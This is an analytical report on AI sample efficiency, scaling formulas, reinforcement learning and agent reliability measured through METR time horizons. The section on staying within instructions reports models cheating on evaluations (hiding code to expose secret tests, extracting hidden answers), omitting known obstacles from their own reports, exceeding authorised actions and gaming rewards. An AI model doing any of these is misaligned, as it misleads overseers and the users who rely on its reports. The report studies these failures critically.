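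Smaller companies are working on tools for training models from deployment. Mind Lab, a Chinese team, wants to make training a model as simple as using one, according to Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab published research in 2025 on distillation from a model's own answers, the technique behind the Microsoft method. CLaaS, still a prototype, connects to an existing agent with one line of code, but the customer must supply the program that judges the agent's work.

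## Whether scale closes the gap in sample efficiency

A firm that trains an assistant on its own work will never have trillions of examples. It might correct a few hundred expense reports a year, so it matters a lot how much the assistant learns from each correction. Developers have mostly made up for poor sample efficiency with more data and larger models. This makes models better, but it doesn't necessarily make them learn more from each example.

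### Words heard and tokens read

*Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that children encounter about 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Other estimates for young children run as high as a million words a month, which would come to 144 million over 12 years. The total by age 12 is therefore roughly 100 million words.

*CypherTurn* (2026) lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training text for DeepSeek-V3, 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, which came out in February 2026. A token is often only part of a word, but that barely changes the comparison with a child. These models were trained on roughly 100,000 to 1.2 million times as much language as a twelve-year-old has encountered.

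In some ways this ratio overstates the gap. Amodei points out that evolution had already shaped the child's brain. A child also sees, touches and moves, and hearing "cup" while holding one probably teaches more than reading the word in a sentence. And the models learn much more than the child does, including law, medicine, programming and many languages. A fairer ratio would count only the text a model needs to match a twelve-year-old, and nobody knows how much that is.

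The first two points have replies. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so it holds less than a gigabyte. That is too little for a library's worth of knowledge, but it could encode a very good way of learning, which the models seem to lack. Children born blind become fluent speakers, so sight can't explain most of the difference in how much language children and models need. The ratio also understates the child's efficiency, because it leaves out learning to walk, use tools and read faces, which the child does in the same twelve years.

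### Children speed up and small models don't

One way to take breadth out of the comparison is to train a model on the kind of speech children hear. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, did this and compared how vocabulary grows in each. His analysis builds on the idea that each word is a bucket, and that hearing the word adds a drop. When the bucket is full, the child starts to say the word. He writes a child's ability at age t as

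θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H

Here ξ is the child's basic efficiency, a₀ is a reference age and H is waking hours. The important number is κ, which determines whether later drops are bigger than earlier ones. If κ is 1, all drops are the same size, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds that the child says a particular word. If κ is 10.6, doubling the age multiplies those odds by more than 1,500.

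Frank used vocabulary checklists in English, Norwegian or Japanese that the parents of 1,841 children had each filled in at least three times. κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the datasets. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

He then trained versions of GPT-2 on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Their values of κ clustered around 1, meaning that later input contributed no more to learning than earlier input. This held both when he followed one model through its training and when he trained separate models on larger and larger samples.

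This quantifies Lampinen's complaint that what a model has already learned does too little to speed up later learning. It is also what one would expect if Sutskever is right that models generalise much worse than people. But Frank's evidence doesn't show why children's learning accelerates. Their memory and mental speed improve as they grow, and they also use the words they know to work out new ones. Only the second would be a lesson for AI developers. Parents also reported the words their children said, not the ones they understood, so some of the acceleration may come from better control of speech. GPT-2 is also a small, old design. A much larger model could behave differently, though it would be hard to test one on so little text without it memorising the text.

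### Fewer moves than a person

Models seem to need far fewer examples when they learn inside the context window. The accountant's assistant needed one correction on Monday, not thousands, and the best recent models can do the same with rules that no one has explained to them.

ARC Prize measured this by counting actions in ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly with OpenAI's own context features. About 500 members of the public played the games before the benchmark launched. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels and used 51.7% fewer on average.

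ARC Prize had expected people to keep this advantage even after AI could finish the games, because a model might need far more exploration to finish them. Instead, it found that frontier models either fail to understand a game or, once they do, play about as efficiently as people.

The baseline is fairly strong because it leaves out players who gave up. The games also require only very basic knowledge, so Astra couldn't win by remembering facts. But counting actions doesn't measure how much Astra reasons between them. It can reason at great length between two moves, and its run at that setting cost over $17,000. Using more reasoning to take fewer actions is usually worthwhile for a robot or a laboratory, where each action takes time and may break something. Astra also achieved this result only with the harness that preserves its earlier reasoning.

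So the same model can learn very inefficiently in training and efficiently in use. Frank notes that models usually become good at in-context learning only after training on far more data than a child receives. Patel thinks the inefficiency of training matters little for anything a model can learn within a session.

The gap in sample efficiency matters more for skills that have to be trained into the weights. Patel's clearest example is robotics. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so he concludes that the hardware is mostly good enough but the learning algorithm isn't. Without a better algorithm, developers have to collect data in a thousand homes on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

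### What the Chinchilla formula implies

The best-known formula for the effect of scale comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights (parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

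Suppose a developer has 10^8 tokens, about a childhood's worth. D^b is then about 174, and the last term is 410.7/174, or about 2.4. With 10^13 tokens, the last term is 0.09. A bigger network can't change either number, because N appears only in the middle term. With a trillion weights, that term is already down to 0.03.

According to the formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 4.05 after training on a childhood's worth of text, equivalent to choosing among 58 equally likely tokens. After 10^13 tokens, the loss would be 1.78, equivalent to choosing among six. Halving the data term takes about twelve times as much data, however large the model is. On this account, scale compensates for low sample efficiency without improving it.

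The formula, though, is a curve fitted to experiments in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A childhood's worth of tokens is a fiftieth of the minimum, and 10^13 is twenty times the maximum.

The formula also assumes that a model sees each piece of text once, whereas a developer with only 10^8 tokens would repeat them many times. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested it on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, repeated as many times as helped. Because the formula adds separate terms for model size and data, cutting the data should raise the loss of small and large models by the same amount. In their experiments, it raised the loss of large models more. Their proposed formula, in which the effects of model size and data depend on each other, fits much better.

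Their model with 1.4 billion weights reached a loss of 3.35 on 100 million tokens, well below the supposed minimum of 4.05. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the text and the way of dividing it into tokens differ. Still, the Chinchilla constants describe one way of training, and a developer with spare computing power can get more out of the same text.

### Getting more out of the same text

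Developers have a practical reason to close the gap. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 10 or 100 million words of training text, much of it transcribed speech, subtitles and children's books. In one of its tests, BLiMP, the model must pick the grammatical sentence from each pair of nearly identical ones, so guessing would score 50%. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the organisers' GPT-2 baseline scored 65.2% when trained on 10 million words. GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words, scored 71.7% with the same amount of training text and a quarter as many weights.

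Hiding words during training helps because one sentence can supply many different exercises. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner in the language-task ranking for models trained on 10 million words also hid words, and changed which ones it hid as training went on. But better grammar doesn't guarantee better results on other tasks. The looped version of GPT-BERT beat the GPT-2 baseline by six points on BLiMP, a grammar test, but did worse at tracking what happens to objects in a story, scoring 15.8% against 19.1%.

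BabyLM's current rules allow ten passes over the text, and its scores don't translate directly into an amount of data saved. Kim and colleagues removed the limit on computing power, trained models on 200 million tokens, and measured how much data they saved. With the usual settings, too many passes or weights made the models memorise the text and perform worse. Weight decay up to 30 times as strong as usual prevented this. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, since each model picks up somewhat different patterns.

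Five models with 1.4 billion weights each, combined in this way, did as well as the usual method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an estimate for infinitely many models of infinite size. A company wouldn't have to keep running all the models, since Kim and colleagues distilled eight of them into a single small model and kept 83% of the improvement.

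They report a much larger data saving, 17.5 times, for extra training in mathematics. Eight copies of a pretrained model with 3 billion weights, trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests, while one copy trained in the standard way on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of that gain came from better settings, which the run on the full data didn't get, so the true saving is probably smaller. Still, this is closer to a firm's situation than training from scratch, because the firm would also start from a pretrained model.

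In 2026, Xu and colleagues went further by also training the model to predict the next token from a copy of the text with random gaps. Added to strong weight decay, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much data. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest equivalent increase in data for a model trained from scratch. The model has 1.8 billion parameters and trains on 100 million tokens for up to 960 passes. Training repeatedly pushes the model away from the solution it has found and lets it settle into another. A copy is saved each time it settles, and each later copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before. At the end, the researchers combine the copies, giving more weight to the more useful ones.

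By their own calculation, the reference model would need 12.9 times as much data to match this. Most of them work at Q Labs, which runs the public challenge behind the comparison. The reference model is fairly plain, and an ordinary group of eight models already reached a factor of about 10. The new method raised this to 12 with the same number of passes, and nearly four times as many passes raised it only to 12.9. Factors from different papers can't be multiplied together, because the papers use different reference models and overlapping tricks.

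*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested an approach that resembles a crude substitute for evolution. Before a model reads any ordinary text, it trains on artificial patterns, such as long strings of brackets that must close properly, or grids of symbols that change according to a hidden rule. This is meant to prepare the model to learn language better. Earlier work had reported gains of several per cent.

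Stern and colleagues reproduced one such gain, of 5.4%, but it vanished when they changed the network's random starting values. The artificial patterns never helped when they had to share a fixed computing budget with ordinary text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, training on the same text again worked better. Given extra computing power, the patterns did help models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child gets, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. The models also forgot the patterns once they moved on to language. These results count against these particular patterns more than against the general idea, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find better ones.

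Taken at face value, a 12.9-fold improvement would reduce a 100,000-fold gap to about 8,000-fold. Part of the remaining gap reflects breadth rather than inefficiency. But the gains already seem to be levelling off at the largest computing budgets, so closing the rest looks like a research problem by the test at the start of this report. The main reason to doubt this is that few people have worked on the problem with serious resources. Kim and colleagues expect their savings to hold for larger amounts of text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and a frontier developer has thousands of times more.

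### Why reinforcement learning needs so many attempts

When a model learns from text, every token tells it something. In RL it may work for two hours and receive one verdict at the end. If it passes with probability p, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way. The most a pass/fail verdict can carry is 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and one more failure is no surprise.

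An attempt yields at most one bit, however long it is. A loss of 1.78 corresponds to about 2.6 bits per token, so a document of 10,000 tokens contains about 26,000 bits. Comparing the two totals exaggerates the contrast, since most of the document's bits are detail that no model could learn to predict, and the single bit records something important, whether the job got done. But if a 10,000-token attempt fails, that bit doesn't identify which tokens caused the failure.

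GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, works especially poorly on hard tasks. If a model makes 16 attempts with a 1% success rate, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail. Every attempt's reward then equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them.

Patel quotes Toby Ord, who estimates from OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models that it would take roughly a million times more RL computing to get an improvement like the one between two generations of GPT. Progress since December 2025 has been faster than that estimate would suggest, though outsiders can't tell how much computing went into it. Patel argues more generally that pretraining follows a well-established trend over a huge range, while nobody has published a comparable trend for RL.

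Developers can get more information from each attempt, most simply by choosing tasks of the right difficulty. A task that the model completes half the time yields about twelve times as much information as one it completes 1% of the time. Pretraining and worked examples also help, by raising the success rate from near zero before RL starts.

They can also give partial credit. If software checks ten steps of a tax return separately, the results can carry up to ten bits and show where the work went wrong. But someone has to write the checks, and the model can learn to trick each one, as Cursor found with invalid tool requests. The value functions that Silver and Sutton favour do something similar without separate checks. Replay, as in CLaaS, gets more training out of each attempt but adds no new information.

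Feedback in words provides the most information. Suppose the accountant's firm has 32 expense categories and the assistant has no idea which one is right for a client dinner. If it guesses "entertainment" and gets a thumbs down, it rules out only that category and gains less than 0.05 bits. If she tells it the right category, it gains 5 bits, and her reason may settle many other cases. Self-distillation can train such feedback into the model's weights, but *Denser ≠ Better* found that this risks harming related skills.

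## Whether reliability is rising fast enough

The accountant could accept an assistant that learns slowly if she could stop checking its work on the jobs it can already do. How soon she can stop checking depends heavily on the success rate she needs.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best-known measure is the time horizon used by the AI evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR pays specialists to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where it crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not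 how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The curve has this form:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is T₈₀ = T₅₀ / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β makes the curve flatter and the gap wider.

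Recent Claude models can complete much longer tasks at a 50% success rate than at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's time horizons on METR's older set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. In May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. Its 80% horizon was therefore at most 19% of its 50% horizon, compared with 9% for Opus 4.5.

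Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 METR software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but solved only four of them reliably.

All these figures are rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) announced its current set of 228 tasks, it said that 31 of them should take a person at least eight hours, but that it had timed people on only five of those. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR were reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

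The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliable performance can't be inferred from a 50% success rate, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. This is a good reason not to treat the 50% horizon as the length of job one can safely hand over, but it doesn't show that reliability has stalled. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew almost equally fast, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days. If horizons now double every four months, a fivefold gap means that the 80% horizon reaches a given length about nine months after the 50% horizon does.

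### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the gap in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a long task consists of many steps, each of which could end the attempt, and the risk per minute of human work never changes. This resembles LeCun's formula for errors in long answers, but Ord used it to describe test results instead of to prove a limit. The chance of success is then

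S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate. Setting S(t) to a required success rate p and solving for t gives T_p = −ln p / λ. The failure rate cancels when one horizon is divided by another:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, as with a radioactive atom. Each further half-life of work halves the chance of success again.

If agents failed at a constant rate, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but its measured horizon is 27 minutes. Mythos Preview would have a horizon of at least 5 hours 9 minutes, but its measured horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. Agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, and less often on long ones.

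Ord changed his mind in February 2026, concluding that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a preprint that uses METR's data, explains that the curve can't show this, because an agent's failure rate may be constant within each task but differ between tasks.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are familiar and half are unfamiliar, and its half-life is 30 hours on the familiar ones and 30 minutes on the unfamiliar ones. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds at 98% of the familiar ones and 25% of the unfamiliar ones, or 61% on average. On four-hour tasks, the rates are 91% and almost zero, or 46% on average. If the agent had the same constant failure rate on all tasks, the average would have fallen from 61% to 14%. The overall curve flattens because almost all the remaining successes come from familiar tasks, even though the agent's hourly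 failure rate on each kind of task stays constant.

People also show a wide gap between their 50% and 80% horizons. Zhao cites an analysis by Fergus Hamilton that fits the curve S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ would be 1 if the failure rate were constant. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models but only about 0.37 for people. With that value, the 80% horizon of METR's human specialists would be about a twentieth of their 50% horizon. A wide gap is therefore not a defect peculiar to language models, and it arises partly because some two-hour tasks are much harder than others for whoever attempts them.

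### What another nine would take

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. METR doesn't publish horizons for such high success rates, so the table shows what different curves imply, starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The second column uses Ord's constant failure rate. The third uses the shape of METR's curve, with β chosen to match Mythos Preview's 80% horizon.

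| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve shape |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min |
| 99.9% | 83 s | 16 s |

With a constant failure rate, each extra nine of reliability makes the horizon about ten times shorter. Developers would need 3.3 doublings to get back to the same length, which takes about 13 months at four months per doubling, or about 16 months with the other curve. A system with a 16-hour horizon at 99% would arrive two to two and a half years after one with the same horizon at 50%, some time in 2028.

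That date depends on the assumptions behind it, and the doubling time alone makes a large difference. METR's January 2026 estimates were 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019. Adding a nine would take ten months at the fastest of these rates and 21 months at the slowest.

Nobody knows the shape of the curve near 100% success either. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve implies seven seconds. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends it can measure. But testing this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If the scoring program rejected correct answers on one task in fifty, a perfect agent would score only 98%.

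The last failures may also differ in kind from the earlier ones, as Karpathy learned to expect from self-driving cars. In his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he used these cars to explain why his "march of nines" gets no easier. A demonstration drive needs to work only once, so an impressive one can come very early. After that, the car keeps meeting rare situations that each need their own fix. He thought self-driving was still nowhere near finished, and noted that even Waymo, which carries passengers without a driver, had few cars on the road.

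Rare failures are also slow to find. A team that wants to study ten failures needs about 100 trips if the car succeeds 90% of the time, but 10,000 if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. Developers of software agents can find failures faster because they can run thousands of copies at once and record far more sessions than any fleet of cars makes trips. Office mistakes are also rarely fatal, so many jobs require less reliability than driving does.

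If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time, as Karpathy says. His rule and METR's trend differ only in how long each nine takes. At 13 months per nine, the decade he predicts would be long enough to add nine more, which is far more reliability than an accountant needs or can offer her own clients. His estimate makes sense only if progress on rare failures is much slower than METR's trend, or if other gaps take most of the time.

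### Repeated attempts at the same task

An agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance of succeeding on every task, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. The second agent would be much more useful to someone who could tell which tasks it would succeed on.

Real agents fall in between. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, all attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases across METR's data. If attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

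A stricter test requires several successes in a row. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of four straight successes would be a quarter of its ordinary horizon if outcomes depended only on luck and the failure rate were constant. It would equal the ordinary horizon if the agent either always or never solved any given task. Zhao cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that found the four-success horizon was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary one on average.

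If consistency were falling behind, the penalty for requiring four successes should be larger in stronger models. Zhao's estimates for the current task set show no sign of this. They imply that the penalty is typically a factor of 2.5 across all 20 models and 2.0 among the ten strongest. But Zhao doesn't interpret the difference, since it could come from how the test tasks happen to match each model's ability.

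The repeated attempts also bear on Ord's second view. In Zhao's main analyses, no model's results clearly show a failure rate that falls as the task goes on. For the five strongest models in the older data, the results suggest that the rate rises. Errors may accumulate within a task, or a task that takes a person twice as long could be more than twice as hard for the agent. Testing agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task would be necessary to separate these explanations. Zhao also lists several assumptions that the data can't test, and the finding weakens in the newer data.

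### What a success rate leaves out

Even a precise success rate would leave out much of what the accountant needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) borrows four measures from fields such as nuclear power, where engineers have long had to plan for failure.

Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it still works when conditions change, for example when a client sends a blurred photograph of a receipt instead of a PDF. Predictability is whether it signals when it is likely to fail, with stated confidence that matches its accuracy. Safety is how bad its failures are. Two assistants that each get 95 reports in 100 right could differ on all four. One might always get foreign receipts wrong but flag them, while the other might make five random mistakes with complete confidence,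 one of which sends a client's money to the wrong account.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, which an average can hide. For agents that act on the world or keep memories, the survey also recommends measuring whether people can undo what the agent did and whether they can keep it under control. It advises testers to examine everything an agent did, because an agent can reach the right answer after deleting a file it should not have touched.

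Predictability probably matters most for how soon agents become dependable enough to use. In the earlier example of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, the agent succeeded on only 61% of one-hour tasks overall, but on 98% of the familiar ones. If it could tell which tasks were familiar, it could do those and return the rest. Its success rate on the tasks it attempted would then be close to 99%, without any improvement in its skills. OpenAI's SimpleQA results, described earlier, suggest that GPT-5-thinking-mini could only partly make this kind of distinction.

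### Success rates on real work

METR's tasks also lack some of the difficulties of most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that software scores every task, that agents don't have to work with anyone else, and that few tasks punish mistakes or limit resources. For this reason, he warns against reading too much even into the 80% figures. METR accepts these limits, and in follow-up work it found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

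Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares the benchmark with records of how AI companies' own staff use their models. By his reading, models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times longer. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted.

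Part of the difference comes from how the two sides measure human time. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam reports estimates that a specialist who knows it could be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a threefold or fourfold gap. The slow growth is harder to interpret, because staff choose what to delegate. As models improve, researchers may give them vaguer or more difficult requests of the same length, which would hold the success rate down. Still, records of real work deserve more weight than a benchmark for judging what an employer can rely on, and these records suggest that 80% success on hour-long tasks was still out of reach in ordinary use.

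Epoch AI's staff reached a similar verdict after trying six models on their own jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

### Staying within instructions

An assistant that invents a receipt to balance the accounts is not reliable, even though it produces the requested total. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

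METR could treat these attempts in three ways, and the 50% horizon depended almost entirely on the choice:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | over 270 h | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, because leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR also warns that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may reflect the test as much as Sol. Even so, the more than twentyfold gap between the first and last readings shows that a model can get results on much longer tasks than it completes by permitted means.

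The same weakness has delayed a product. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. According to the company's safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, the assistant might tell the accountant that it has entered all the month's receipts, without mentioning the three it couldn't read. Such errors are especially harmful because they defeat her main way of deciding what to check.

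In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often does more than the user asked. He says most of the feedback he saw was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with. These impressions come from the first days after release, but they match the safety report.

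Success on well-defined tasks looks like an engineering problem so far, since the 50% and 80% horizons have both grown steadily. It is less clear whether following instructions is one too. More training has made models better at satisfying graders, including in ways nobody intended, and at least one kind of honest reporting got worse from one release to the next. Developers may still fix this with known methods, as Cursor did when it found its model gaming the reward, but stronger models will also find new ways to game it.

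### Checking, voting and retrying

Users can build a more reliable system around an unreliable model instead of waiting for a better one. How well this works depends mostly on how much effort it takes to check the model's output.

Suppose an accountant takes an hour to do an expense report, and an AI assistant gets 80% of reports right. If she can check each report in six minutes and redoes the bad ones, she spends an average of 18 minutes per report. Raising the assistant's success rate to 99% would cut this to about seven minutes, so she already gets most of the benefit at 80%. But if a proper check takes 50 minutes, because she has to go back through every receipt, she spends an average of 62 minutes and would be better off without the assistant. This helps explain why programmers, whose tests can run in seconds, have gained so much from agents that still fail often.

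Another model can check the reports, but how much this helps depends on the errors it misses. If 20 of 100 reports are wrong, and the checker catches 18 of them and accepts every good report, then 2 of the 82 accepted reports are wrong, or 2.4%. If the checker is a copy of the same model and shares many of its misconceptions, it might catch only 10, and 10 of the 90 accepted reports would be wrong, or 11%.

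Retrying is very effective when failures are random and something can detect them. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would then succeed within two attempts 96% of the time and within three 99.2% of the time. But the agreement between METR's repeated runs means failures are often not random. The GPT-5 agent, for example, always solved a third of its tasks and never solved another third. If it solved each of the rest half the time, it would succeed on 50% of tasks in one attempt and 62.5% in three, and no number of attempts would take it past 67%. If all its failures were random, it would succeed on 87.5% of tasks within three attempts.

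Voting needs no checker, but it improves reliability less. With independent attempts and an 80% success rate, a vote among three is right about 90% of the time and a vote among five about 94%. Voting would not help the GPT-5 agent in the example, because it would not change the results on tasks the agent always gets right or always gets wrong, and the agent would still be right half the time on the rest. Voting also requires directly comparable answers, so it works much better for choosing an expense category than for designing a program.

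These methods multiply the cost of computing, and extra spending eventually stops being worthwhile. METR has tried to measure when that happens on a research task. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. People needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% of improvement. The best agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300, and the weakest were never cheaper. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but further checks showed that their gains were random noise. A system that makes many attempts and keeps the best score is likely to select lucky results like these.

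Rerunning a model like Sol until a test passes is also likely to select cheating, because each attempt gives the model another chance to find a flaw in the test, and the harness accepts whatever passes. Some work also allows only one attempt. The assistant can draft a payment five times and compare the drafts, but once it has sent the money, neither a vote nor a retry can reverse the payment. The accountant will probably want to approve such actions first, even if the assistant is right 99% of the time.

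## How earlier claims about AI's limits turned out

Researchers have often described weaknesses of neural networks as permanent, and some of those weaknesses later disappeared. In Patel's summary of the optimists' view, the supposedly fundamental problems of language processing "collapsed against the flood of compute", and more compute will also close the gaps in continual learning and sample efficiency. Selected examples can support either this view or the opposite one.

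The comparison below includes only testable claims that a named author made at a known date, and only if the author traced the weakness to the way neural networks or language models work. A limit counts as closed if AI systems now do about as well as people on the kind of test the author had in mind. It is partly closed if they have improved greatly but still fail in the way the author described, and open if that failure is still normal. The ratings are as of early December 2026.

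### Combining familiar words

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system that stores the thought as a relation with three slots has this ability automatically, because any name can go in any slot. A neural network has no such slots by default, so it might handle one sentence and fail on the other.

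Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint was partly about explanation. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences. A list of all four would produce perfect behaviour, but it wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three. Fodor and Pylyshyn also allowed that networks might implement a symbolic system, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out. Only the behaviour can be tested directly, so the verdict on their claim depends on that.

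In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small transformer on many invented languages. In one, "fep" might stand for a coloured disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the previous disc three times". The model saw a few examples from a new language and had to interpret a combination it had never seen. Lake and Baroni reported that after this practice, which researchers call meta-learning, the model did as well as people, who had needed no special practice. But Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside its practice and behaved inconsistently on many familiar ones.

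That evidence comes from a small model built for one task, but Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the gap is "smaller than ever before" for neural networks in general. Large language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Yet a misspelling or a change in capitalization can lead a model to give an unsafe answer it would otherwise withhold. Scale and broader training have removed most of the failure but have not provided the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, so this limit has been partly overcome.

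### Pronouns and coloured grids

In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a test made of paired sentences called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Because the two sentences differ by only one word, a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right exactly half the time. Levesque thought that a program would need common sense to do well, and that statistics about which words occur together wouldn't be enough. Modern language models didn't exist yet, so his claim fits the inclusion rule only loosely.

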